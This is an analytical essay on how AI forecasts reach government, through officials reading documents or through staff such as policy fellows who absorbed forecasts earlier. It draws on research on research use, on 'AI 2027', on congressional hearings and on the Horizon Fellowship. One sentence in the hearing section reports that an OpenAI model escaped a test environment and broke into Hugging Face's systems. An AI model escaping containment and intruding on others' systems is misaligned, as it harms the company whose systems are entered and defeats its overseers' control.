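# Personnel and Documents as Channels by Which AI Forecasts Influence Government

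## Two ways a forecast can reach government

An AI forecast is a published estimate or scenario of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of capability, or of how likely it is to cause some harm. Some forecasters survey researchers, some extrapolate trends in computing power, and some write out a possible future year by year. In *The Precipice* (2020), for example, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI with goals at odds with ours destroys humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years. A government that expects human-level AI in five years should probably act differently from one that expects it in fifty. Forecasts can reach government through documents that officials read, or through people who were persuaded by a forecast years before they became officials.

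An invented case shows the difference. In 2019 a graduate student in economics reads a report that gives even odds that machines will do most paid work as well as people by 2040. She finds the reasoning hard to dismiss, argues about it with friends, and later forgets most of the numbers. In 2023 she joins a government technology department, where one of her first jobs is to write a memo on whether the department should fund a team to test new AI models. She recommends funding one soon. Her director, who has never heard of the report, signs the memo, which cites no sources.

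The report quite possibly affected the decision, though ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and she might have written the same memo because of that alone. If the report did matter, it was because she arrived with a forecast-derived view, which is a belief about AI's pace or danger that a person holds at least partly because of forecasts, whether or not they cite them. When people with such views take government posts and act on those views, the forecast influences government through the **personnel channel**.

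If she had never seen the report as a student, and a colleague had instead put it on her desk in 2023 or briefed her director on it, the influence would have run through the **document channel**, in which officials read a forecast or hear a briefing on it while in post.

A forecast reaches government through personnel if the reader encountered it before taking office, and through documents if the reader encountered it while in office. Citations don't distinguish the two channels, because an official can read a report at work and leave it out of a memo, while a new recruit can cite a favourite report she read before joining. If she also gives that report to her director, both channels are involved. The 2019 report would have no citations in either version of the story.

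### What research leaves behind besides the text

Allan Dafoe, who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group at Oxford, drew a related contrast for research in general. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, starts from a simple two-stage model in which research can supply assets for an important decision about AI that a general, a chief executive or a head of state will later make. These assets include written answers, but also advisers who know the subject, the standing that gets those advisers a hearing, and a shared sense of the risks.

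Under what Dafoe calls the product model, the value of research lies mainly in its written answers to specific questions. This model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows in advance what a usable result would look like. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from helping the people around the research gain expertise and authority and meet each other, and from senior researchers training juniors and placing them in jobs. Dafoe favours the field-building model for AI governance and estimates that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than the written product. For AI safety research, he thinks the product accounts for a larger share of the value, though still less than half.

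His reason is that any blueprint drafted many years ahead, such as one for the international control of AI, will almost certainly fail, because too much depends on details that nobody can yet know. But the people who tried to draft it will have learned a great deal that they can use when a plan is needed.

The 80% is Dafoe's judgement. He does not derive it from data, and it is hard to see what unit could be used to compare a paper with a well-trained adviser. He notes that researchers have an incentive to tell funders that the value of their work lies in its products, but the head of a centre that trains researchers also has some incentive to say that it lies in the people trained. These points don't show that the figure is wrong, but they are reasons not to use it in a calculation.

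Dafoe's estimate also covers AI governance research as a whole, and forecasts are an unusual part of it. A date or a percentage fits in a headline, while a treaty design needs someone to explain it. The written product might therefore account for more of a forecast's value than Dafoe allows for research in general. One could also argue that people aren't persuaded by a bare number until someone they trust vouches for it. Dafoe wasn't asking about forecasts specifically, so his estimate doesn't settle the question.

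The product model describes the document channel fairly well, since in both someone writes an answer and a decision-maker reads it. The field-building model is wider than the personnel channel. It includes placing people, but it also includes building a researcher's reputation, which may be what gets a report read by a minister. Influence "outside the written product" therefore does not all come through the personnel channel. The balance should also shift with time. Dafoe notes that written products matter more once a problem comes into focus and somebody has to draft a solution, so an estimate from 2020 may already understate the product's share in countries that have moved on to drafting rules.

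His historical example involves a published forecast that influenced a reader decades later. In 1913 H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched what they would do to world politics. On Dafoe's account, this helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see in advance that such weapons would need global control. But when governments tried to agree on control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, bargaining between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a few personalities. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost scuttled the plan, and Bernard Baruch, its advocate, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that experts need trusted access to the people with power. The episode also shows a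 risk of the personnel channel, since the people with access included Groves and Baruch.

### How officials use what they have read

Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who spent much of her career studying how governments use research, distinguished two kinds of use, both of which can occur through either personnel or documents. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes them in her terms. Instrumental use applies research directly to a decision, while conceptual use changes how officials think about a problem and its possible solutions.

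Weiss thought instrumental use was rare. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 article of that name, lists the conditions needed for a study to settle a decision. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and strong, reach those people while they are still considering the question, and not conflict with powerful political interests. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect this routinely. Far more often, she argued, concepts and general findings spread through the informed public over years and change what people think the problem is. She called this the enlightenment model.

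Some evidence comes from interviews in the 1970s, in which Weiss and her colleagues asked 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies whether they consciously used social science research in reaching decisions. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) reports that only 7% could describe a specific use, even though the interviewers pressed them to the point of "nagging". Another 50% described general uses, such as keeping up with the field, and 10% said they used research but couldn't say how. About 22% said they did not use it consciously, though many thought it had influenced them somehow. The remaining 11% said they never used it.

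Weiss did not find the vagueness surprising. Even scientists, who have a duty to cite their sources, struggle to say where their ideas came from, and officials have no such duty. Similarly, the economist in the invented case might honestly say no if an interviewer asked her in 2023 whether a forecast had shaped her memo.

The 7% is weak evidence about AI because it comes from officials describing their own habits, in one field, half a century ago, and the research in question was a large literature on things like outpatient care. A single report with an alarming date in it may well be easier to remember. The general pattern also has exceptions. In an interview with Dale (2003), in *In Conversation*, Weiss said that research rarely causes a specific law to pass, but then mentioned at least three environmental laws in Ukraine that rested on research.

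Instrumental use, in which research reaches an official's desk, is a standard example of the document channel. Enlightenment is harder to place because it describes how people absorb ideas, whatever their job at the time. Many of the mental health officials absorbed research while in office, so they were influenced through the document channel, though slowly and almost invisibly. The economist absorbed it before she entered government. Enlightenment explains how she came to hold a view derived from forecasts, and the personnel channel begins when she is hired.

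When a forecast seems to have shaped a policy but no document mentions it, staff may have brought its ideas with them when they joined, or officials may have read it at work. Weiss's officials used things they read at work and left no trace of having done so.

In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to fellow evaluators, Weiss observed that many decisions are never made at any identifiable meeting. Small steps in different offices close off options until a policy exists, and sometimes hiring new people determines what an organisation can do. In such conditions, people act on what she called their "current stock of knowledge" rather than look for a report, so whoever supplied that knowledge beforehand has the advantage. She also thought that staff were probably the most immediate source of research findings for policymakers, most of whom are too busy to read the reports themselves.

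### Experts who take the posts

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the fullest account of how a group of experts gets its ideas into the state. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in some domain. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and what would help, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

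The process begins when officials face a problem whose workings they don't understand, and often only a crisis makes them notice that they don't. They turn to specialists and delegate to them. Members of the network take up positions in advisory and regulatory bodies, and the government gradually adopts their view of the problem. Haas wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers". Articles in the special issue trace versions of this process in nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer.

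This is roughly the personnel channel, though Haas also gives documents some role. A report that makes the news can itself be the shock that sends officials looking for experts. A forecast might likewise lead officials to consult experts, who would then influence policy.

Haas's account fits AI forecasts awkwardly in one respect. He says that officials facing uncertainty want experts to explain how a process works and what would follow from acting on it, and he specifically excludes guesses about the probability of discrete events. "Even odds of human-level AI by 2040" is such a guess. If Haas is right, a bare timeline is not the kind of advice that moves a government. Someone who can explain why the date might be near, and what the department could do about it, comes much closer to offering what officials want.

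It is also unclear whether people who take AI forecasts seriously amount to an epistemic community. Many of them share a worry and a policy project, but it is more doubtful that they share standards of evidence. A survey of experts and an extrapolation from computing power can give quite different dates, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Haas notes that politics tends to settle the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions. The theory has been tested less than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had not evolved much since 1992 and that most of the research consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. Such studies can show that experts sometimes carry ideas into government, but not how often they do.

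### Why the route matters for a forecast

Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, an AI forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because it can influence whether governments fund, restrict or test AI.

A forecast can look wrong because the government acted on it. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a serious AI accident in the next five years at 20% if the government does nothing new. Officials believe them and introduce tests that cut the chance to 5%. Five years pass without an accident, and critics call the forecasters alarmists. Yet the 20% may have been accurate, because it assumed no new government action. Over a hundred such forecasts with the same response, about five accidents would happen instead of the twenty forecast, and anyone comparing the two numbers would conclude that the forecasters exaggerate fourfold.

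A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. A government that reads that powerful AI is close may spend heavily on data centres and bring the date forward, giving the forecasters more credit than they deserve. Wells may be an example. He helped Szilard foresee the dangers of atomic weapons, and Szilard went on to help start the American effort to build one.

To judge the 20% forecast fairly, we need to know what would have happened if nobody had published it, which depends on whether it changed policy. Forecasters whose predicted accident doesn't happen can always say that government listened to them and prevented it, and sometimes they are right. But if the department would have introduced the same tests anyway, the forecasters can't claim credit for preventing the accident, and the 20% should be judged as an estimate of the risk with the tests in place.

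How a forecast reaches government affects how easily officials can keep up with revisions and how easily others can trace its influence. An official who reads a forecast while in post has the figure and its stated conditions in front of her, and someone can send her any revision. An economist working in government in 2023 who read a 2019 report before she was hired is relying on what she remembers of it. The forecast date may have moved by ten years since then, and she may not know. Anyone looking for the report's effects in the year or two after publication would also miss her, because she hadn't been hired yet.

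An adviser's unwritten assumption is also harder to challenge than a published forecast, which opponents can criticize line by line. Haas records critics' complaint that handing decisions to specialists narrows the public's access to power. Forecasts give the complaint some force, because a mistaken one can persist inside a government for years. For example, according to Dafoe, Groves did a great deal to persuade American decision-makers that their country would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Groves could keep them persuaded because he controlled the information about nuclear weapons and the world's nuclear supplies that others would have needed to check his forecast.

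## How a forecast document reaches officials and changes decisions

Suppose a colleague puts the 2019 report on the economist's desk in 2023. Somebody has published it, and the colleague has picked it out from everything else on the subject, but it can still fail to influence her department. The economist has to read it or hear a summary and come to believe something new, and her department has to decide something differently as a result.

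Publishing a forecast is the easy step, and language models are making it easier. They did most of the drafting for *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. But a forecast can quickly become outdated. The review cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between rounds only a year apart.

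As more documents are published, it becomes harder to choose which ones an official sees. Mark Beall (2025), who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, told a House committee in written testimony that its members were probably numb to the "countless headlines, reports, and memos" about an AI race with China. Weiss thought that staff did most of the choosing, and journalists do some of it too.

Officials often get a forecast as a summary, and summaries leave out conditions. "A 20% chance of a serious accident if the government does nothing new" easily becomes "a 20% chance of a serious accident". The official may also not believe the forecast. If she already believed it, it changes nothing, even if she quotes it in a speech. An official who is newly convinced still needs the authority to act, a budget, and some idea of what to do.

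These losses multiply, so if each of the four steps after publication worked half the time, one forecast in sixteen would change a decision. Nobody has measured the actual rates for AI forecasts, but researchers have measured some of them for other kinds of evidence.

### What happened when researchers briefed mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested the later steps in two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors there make good subjects because they personally control a lot of local policy. The researchers worked with the national confederation of municipalities, whose conventions attract thousands of local politicians.

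One experiment measured officials' beliefs. During breaks at the conventions, research assistants recruited 764 officials, about half of them mayors, and gave each a tablet. The officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise cognitive skills in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of a real trial of such a programme, at first telling them only where it took place and how many people took part.

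Officials had to bid to see the result. Each started with 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and named the most tickets they would give up. The tablet drew a price at random, and they bought the result if the price was no higher than their bid. Because the bid didn't set the price, they had no reason to bid less than the result was worth to them. The average bid was 45 tickets, which the researchers valued at about US$36, or less than 1% of a mayor's monthly wage, and 99% of officials bid something. However, the experimenters had given them the tickets, which are easier to give up than a town's money or an afternoon of their time.

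Officials who saw a result then guessed again. The researchers modelled the new guess as a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − π) × old belief + π × study result

On average, π was about one third. An official who had expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then saw a trial that found 0.1 would typically end up at about 0.3. Responses varied widely, though. About 28% of officials didn't move at all, 15% moved away from the study's result, and 13% overshot it. Some of this variation comes from rounding, since the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1.

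Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not as much more as the sample sizes seem to justify. Relative to their own prior beliefs, they weighted an American trial with 4,667 participants about five times as heavily as a Michigan trial with 123. A simple statistical model would put the ratio at about 38. If officials treat forecasts the same way, a careful forecast has some advantage over a careless one, but a smaller advantage than it should have.

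The other experiment measured what governments did. At a 2016 convention, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers letters reminding them to pay, a cheap way to raise tax revenue. An instructor explained what the letters look like, went through the trials that had tested them, took questions, and handed out a printed brief. The session drew 37.9% of the invited mayors. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used such letters.

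Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending a session on tax research raised the chance that a mayor's municipality used reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7% among mayors they hadn't invited. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or as high as 20 points. Mayors who attended may have been keener on tax reform to begin with, so the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, then scaled up the difference to allow for invited mayors who didn't come.

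Averaged over all the invited mayors, the effect is only about four points, which is the more relevant figure for anyone who sends out a report without making sure officials read it.

Even the four points overstate what a document can do by itself, because a person taught the session. The researchers later emailed a link to the brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, which was the closest they came to testing the document alone. Few of those mayors clicked on it. The brief may have been more useful to mayors who had heard the talk. Tax officials in their municipalities also developed more accurate beliefs about the letters, and the researchers suggest that having a paper document to pass on may have helped.

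The experimenters also chose which research to show the mayors. They surveyed 60 mayors about their priorities, searched the literature for well-tested policies that matched, and presented the findings at a convention the mayors were already attending. They raise but don't answer the question of how policymakers find research when nobody does this for them. They also can't rule out that recommending the letters without any evidence would have worked equally well.

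### Cities that ran their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines whether governments act on evidence they have produced themselves. It follows up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that grew out of the British government's "nudge unit". In a typical trial, a city department sent some residents a standard letter or email about a matter such as an unpaid fine, sent others a reworded version, and compared the responses. Years later, the researchers asked each department whether it was still using the new version.

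Cities kept the version they had tested in 27% of cases. Researchers and nudge specialists had guessed 32%, which is fairly close, but they expected the strength of the evidence to matter more than it did. Cities kept 30% of the versions that had produced a clear improvement and 25% of those that had seemed to make things worse. The size of the improvement may have mattered somewhat. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, but with so few trials this could be chance.

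Whether the city had already been sending that kind of letter mattered most. Cities kept the new wording after 14 of the 21 trials (67%) that only reworded an existing letter, but kept sending the letter after 6 of the 52 trials (12%) that introduced a new one. The experts had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between these groups, but the actual gap was 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. When a letter already goes out every month, it is someone's job to send it, and changing a paragraph takes almost no effort. Nobody had the job of sending a new letter, and when the trial ended these departments mostly sent nothing. Printing costs don't explain the gap, since it was about as large for emails. When the researchers asked city staff what would have helped them adopt successful versions, staff ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger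 evidence near the bottom.

Adoption was also more common where the city employee who had worked on the trial still had a job there (33% against 19%). Findings may be more likely to be adopted when someone remembers them, or well-run departments may just be better at both retaining staff and adopting good ideas.

If AI policy works at all like this, it should be easier for a forecast to change something a government already does than to start something new. An agency that already licenses chip exports can tighten a threshold, while a new testing body needs a budget, a building and staff. Governments do create such bodies, as Britain did with its AI Security Institute.

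### Why a forecast is harder to act on than a reminder letter

The letters were an especially easy case for research to influence policy. They were inexpensive and uncontroversial, mayors could order them without anyone else's approval, and several trials had shown that they worked. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs might not turn into policy as readily when the policy is expensive or politically sensitive.

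Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities have no such record. Sarma and colleagues point out that hardly any forecasts in the field have come due, so nobody can check how well the forecasters are calibrated. Definitions also vary widely. In the survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, the median for full automation of labour was 2116. A minister can accurately cite the later date to justify delay or the earlier one to justify haste.

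The greater difficulty is that officials can't tell from a forecast alone which action to take. A mayor can learn from a study of reminder letters what happens if the town sends them, but an official who reads that the chance of disaster is 20% still doesn't know whether a particular law would lower it to 15%. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why decision-makers have underused forecasts, and they want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change under a different investment policy or a diplomatic agreement.

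They also want governments to use forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. An agency could likewise write a plan for very capable AI arriving soon and decide in advance what would make it reconsider. The triggers they suggest include AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials would then need to find a forecast plausible and serious enough to plan for, but wouldn't have to believe it. This makes the belief step much easier, although somebody senior still has to order the planning, which the RAND team says rarely happens without direction from the top.

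Two people who fully agree on a forecast can still want different policies, because they weigh risks and benefits differently or have different powers.

People are more eager to read a forecast than a study of tax reminder letters. A vivid forecast can therefore be selected and delivered to officials without a convention or an instructor, as "AI 2027" was.

### "AI 2027" and the vice president

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario that narrates the next few years of AI development. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the story ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and millions of people read it.

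The press helped spread the scenario. On May 15, 2025, the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a long conversation between its columnist Ross Douthat and Kokotajlo. Six days later Douthat released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview he had conducted with the vice president in Rome. In it Vance said that he had read the scenario. When the conversation turned to pausing AI development, he didn't dismiss the idea, but he worried about whether China would pause too.

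"AI 2027" reached Vice President Vance within a few months, but whether it changed his mind is much less clear. Some people who wanted a pause were disappointed because the main lesson he seemed to take from the scenario was that America was in a race. Others replied that American officials had seen every new technology as a contest with China for a decade, so a vice president's willingness even to consider a pause was a large change. Both readings assume that Vance's views came from "AI 2027", but he may have held them already. To find out, someone would have had to ask him the same questions before he read it, as the Brazilian experimenters did with their officials.

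It is also hard to name a decision that followed. The administration kept arguing for deregulation and more data centres. More than a year after the interview, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) said in a passage on AI and jobs that it was unclear how Vance's views might translate into policy. In September 2026, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) still contrasted his unease about some uses of AI with the administration's general enthusiasm.

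In July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) described the administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. "AI 2027" may have contributed to this after a delay, since Weiss's work suggests that research often takes years to have an effect. But the influence of a forecast that is coming true is very hard to separate from that of the events it forecast, and officials could see for themselves that AI systems had become far more capable in those fourteen months.

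"AI 2040: Plan A", the scenario's 2026 follow-up, recommends a policy, which seems meant to supply the missing step between believing a forecast and deciding what to do. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, AI companies would become far more transparent, and superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human abilities, would arrive in 2040. This is closer to the conditional forecast that the RAND team asked for, since it describes what might happen if governments took particular actions. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

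Kokotajlo is also among the people Sarma and colleagues thank for feedback on the RAND report. An official who reads that report but has never read "AI 2027" may still be influenced by its lead author without knowing it.

People infer a great deal from what powerful officials read. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's transcript of a hearing held that June, Beall recalled watching Xi Jinping's New Year speech from his Pentagon office in 2018. On the shelf behind Xi was *The Master Algorithm*, Pedro Domingos's popular book about machine learning. Beall took this as a very clear sign that China's leaders were serious about AI. Perhaps they were, but the book's presence shows only that it reached the shelf, not that Xi read it. There is better evidence in Vance's case, since he said he had read the forecast.

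### Forecasts at a congressional hearing

Forecasts also reach officials through witness testimony, as they did at that hearing on June 25, 2025. According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, Jack Clark, head of policy at the AI company Anthropic, said in his opening statement that it might be possible to build AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. Beall said that nobody knew when very advanced AI would arrive, but that people now spoke of a "San Francisco consensus" that it could come sooner than anyone was prepared for.

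Some members took the subject seriously. Representative Jill Tokuda, citing Beall's testimony, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of such a system. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers. A journalist wrote in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* that this level of awareness would have been unthinkable months before.

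Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken, that he was working on an AGI Safety Act to require that human-level AI be safe and obey the law. He may have seen the written testimony, but he was already working on the bill, so it was not simply a response to the witnesses' forecasts. The sources he showed the committee were a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing human-level AI. Neither is a careful forecast, though the press report does describe what one well-placed person expected.

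The forecasts may have mattered through the witnesses' requests, which varied. Beall wanted a classified programme to test AI systems for the risk that people lose control of them. Clark also wanted better federal testing, but when Representative Nathaniel Moran asked for the single most important thing America wasn't doing, Clark chose electric power. He suggested that the government work backwards from 50 gigawatts of new capacity for frontier AI in 2027. Moran agreed, and said he had met energy companies that morning. A belief that powerful AI is close can support building power stations at least as easily as safeguards, and power stations already had organised support.

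A witness's employer can also affect how legislators receive a forecast. Representative Ashley Hinson pointed out that senior people at Anthropic had come from the Biden administration and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. Anthropic also sells AI, so Clark has a commercial reason to describe it as powerful and imminent. A legislator could discount the date he forecast for either reason, without considering the evidence for it. Hjort and colleagues had a trusted local partner and the backing of well-known universities, and they warn that officials may respond differently to research from other sources.

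Sometimes an event prompts the action that forecasters had sought. Representative Ted Lieu proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face. Lieu cited the incident directly (Quartz, 2026). Years of warnings about such behaviour may have prepared him to see it as a sign of worse to come, but the incident itself is a much simpler explanation for the bill.

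### Briefings by people outside government

Some outsiders bring forecasts to officials in person. Witnesses do so at hearings, and advocates and researchers do so in private meetings with legislators and their staff. This is a mixed form of the document channel, because a person delivers the forecast but holds no government post. Unlike a document, a briefer can answer questions, leave out what the listener doesn't need, and return later with an updated forecast.

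ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, describes the demand for such briefings after an AI policy event in Washington that November. Members of Congress commonly leave the expertise to their staff, who sometimes write a bill or an amendment themselves. Many staffers want to learn more about AI and don't know whom to trust. The post advises AI researchers to find the technology staffer in their own representative's office, mention that they live in the district, and bring a memo of half a page to three pages. By this estimate, preparing for the first meeting takes several hours.

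A short memo can hold one or two forecasts and little of the reasoning behind them. If the staffer doubts the date, the briefer has to defend it on the spot, and the staffer will probably judge the briefer as much as the argument. A constituent who works at an AI company therefore has an advantage over a better-argued document.

Much of briefers' influence is over the details of legislation. The same post describes proposals for the government to license independent organisations to evaluate AI systems. People involved in the drafting had mentioned conditions that some evaluators might fail, such as a ban on taking money from funders with ties to an AI company. A forecast might persuade a member that AI systems should be tested, but it won't help the member decide whose money the testers may accept. A briefer who knows the field can object to such a clause before it becomes law.

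The account is first-hand, but its evidence is limited. It draws on one weekend's conversations, held under rules that forbid naming the other participants, and it doesn't trace any particular briefing to a change in a bill. The author also wants readers to go and talk to Congress, and so has a reason to describe Congress as receptive.

Even a briefer who kept careful records would have trouble telling whether the briefings changed decisions, because offices choose whether to take the meeting. The post says that the staff most interested in talking come from offices already pushing AI safety bills. If a group briefed 100 offices and 30 later backed a bill, compared with 10% of the offices it didn't brief, it could truthfully report that support was three times as common among the offices it had met. But if 25 of those 30 had already planned to back the bill and took the meeting for that reason,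 the briefings won over only five offices.

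## How US policy fellowships place staff in Congress and agencies

A policy fellowship selects and trains specialists, usually pays them, and finds them temporary work in a government office or a think tank. Fellows stay for months or years, much longer than someone who comes in to give a briefing. The economist who read the 2019 report could have entered government through a fellowship. Fellowships are probably the most organised form of the personnel channel in American AI policy, though it is much easier to find out where fellows work than what they believe.

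### From application to permanent job

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began in 2022 as a project inside Open Philanthropy, runs the fellowship that has drawn the most scrutiny. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had been recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he met many people there who knew the technology very well but had no policy experience. He said that hiring them was risky and that it was often easier to teach the basics of AI to someone from policy. Horizon instead teaches technical people how policy works.

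Applicants to the Horizon Fellowship need to know a technology, but they can be self-taught and don't need policy experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a repost of Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, mentions historians, lawyers and doctors among past fellows. University careers offices advertise the fellowship, and so does an effective altruism website, whose *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing gives the cause area as "Global catastrophic risks". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members think advanced AI could be catastrophic. People who look for jobs on that site have probably read more AI forecasts than the average Binghamton student. Horizon may therefore end up with an unusually large number of fellows who expect powerful AI soon, even if it ignores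 applicants' beliefs when choosing among them.

Horizon chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. The 2027 cohort will then train part-time and remotely from January to March while keeping their existing jobs. They will learn how the federal government works and how to write memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. If a fellow first comes across a forecast during this training, before taking a post, any influence it later has through her belongs to the personnel channel. Zwetsloot says Horizon doesn't impart policy positions to fellows, but a guest speaker could still change what they expect from AI without recommending any policy.

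In April and May the fellows look for a host. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get several offers and nearly all find a place. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that someone once compared the process to a dating app. Because offices also choose their fellows, the fellows' influence may be hard to judge, as the influence of briefings is. A senator who already worries about AI is more likely to want a fellow who knows about it, so that interest may explain both the fellow and any AI bill that follows.

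Horizon fellows apply to work in the executive branch, in Congress or at a think tank. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, can go only to think tanks, for six months. Other placements last a year and may be renewable once. Horizon pays base salaries of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows. Senior fellows, a level added for 2027, typically have more than 12 years' experience and will do work such as advising senior decision-makers. Horizon also runs a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people with government or policy experience to executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

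The host office directs the daily work, which may have little to do with forecasts. One early fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. In Congress, according to an Open Philanthropy web page from the fellowship's early days, fellows would draft legislation and educate members and colleagues about technology. Weiss thought that busy policymakers got most of their research from staff. A fellow who is the only person in the office to have studied AI is well placed to supply it. Zwetsloot expects much of the benefit to be of this "nebulous and long-term" kind.

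Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Former fellows can therefore remain a channel for AI forecasts long after the fellowship ends, in jobs that no longer carry Horizon's name.

### Different rules for agencies and Congress

Two news investigations of Horizon, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025), state that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress. The act does allow this for fellows in federal agencies. An IPA assignment is a temporary posting to an agency from a university, a nonprofit or another eligible body. Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, served on one.

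The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* cover executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. They don't mention congressional committees or the offices of senators and representatives. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not much like the bodies already listed. The House and Senate have their own rules for fellows with outside pay, so the two newspapers seem to have treated separate arrangements as one.

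To send someone on an IPA assignment, a nonprofit must, as one of its main functions, provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The host agency certifies that the nonprofit qualifies. The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) also requires the person to have worked for an eligible organisation in a career position for at least 90 days. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can agree to extend it by up to two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, so it can get a full-time AI specialist at no cost.

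The 90-day rule is awkward for a newcomer whose salary starts only with the placement, which may be why some fellows begin outside government. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity graduate who was to start at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, before moving to the executive branch.

An assignee can lead a project and hand out work at an agency, but can't rate or discipline federal employees. Conflict-of-interest law bars assignees from matters in which they, or an organisation they are connected with, have a financial interest. Under OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guidance, agencies should not offer assignees permanent appointments, because the programme is not meant for career changes. That fits poorly with Horizon's advertising, which presents its fellowship as the start of a career in public service,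 though an assignee could perhaps apply for an advertised job afterwards without breaching the guidance.

The House has generally banned private support for its official work since 1977. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* (2022) explains that the ban covers free labour as well as money, but exempts fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and don't give special interests an undue advantage. A member may choose which fellow to take but may not raise money for the programme that sends them. The office also may not give a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, except by adding to the fellow's knowledge. In the manual's example, a drug company's scientist can spend a year with the Science Committee while the company pays her, if she doesn't work on legislation that directly benefits the company.

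The committee admits that the House technically can't enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ. It recommends that offices ask fellows to agree to behave creditably, and it doesn't allow fellows to have House business cards.

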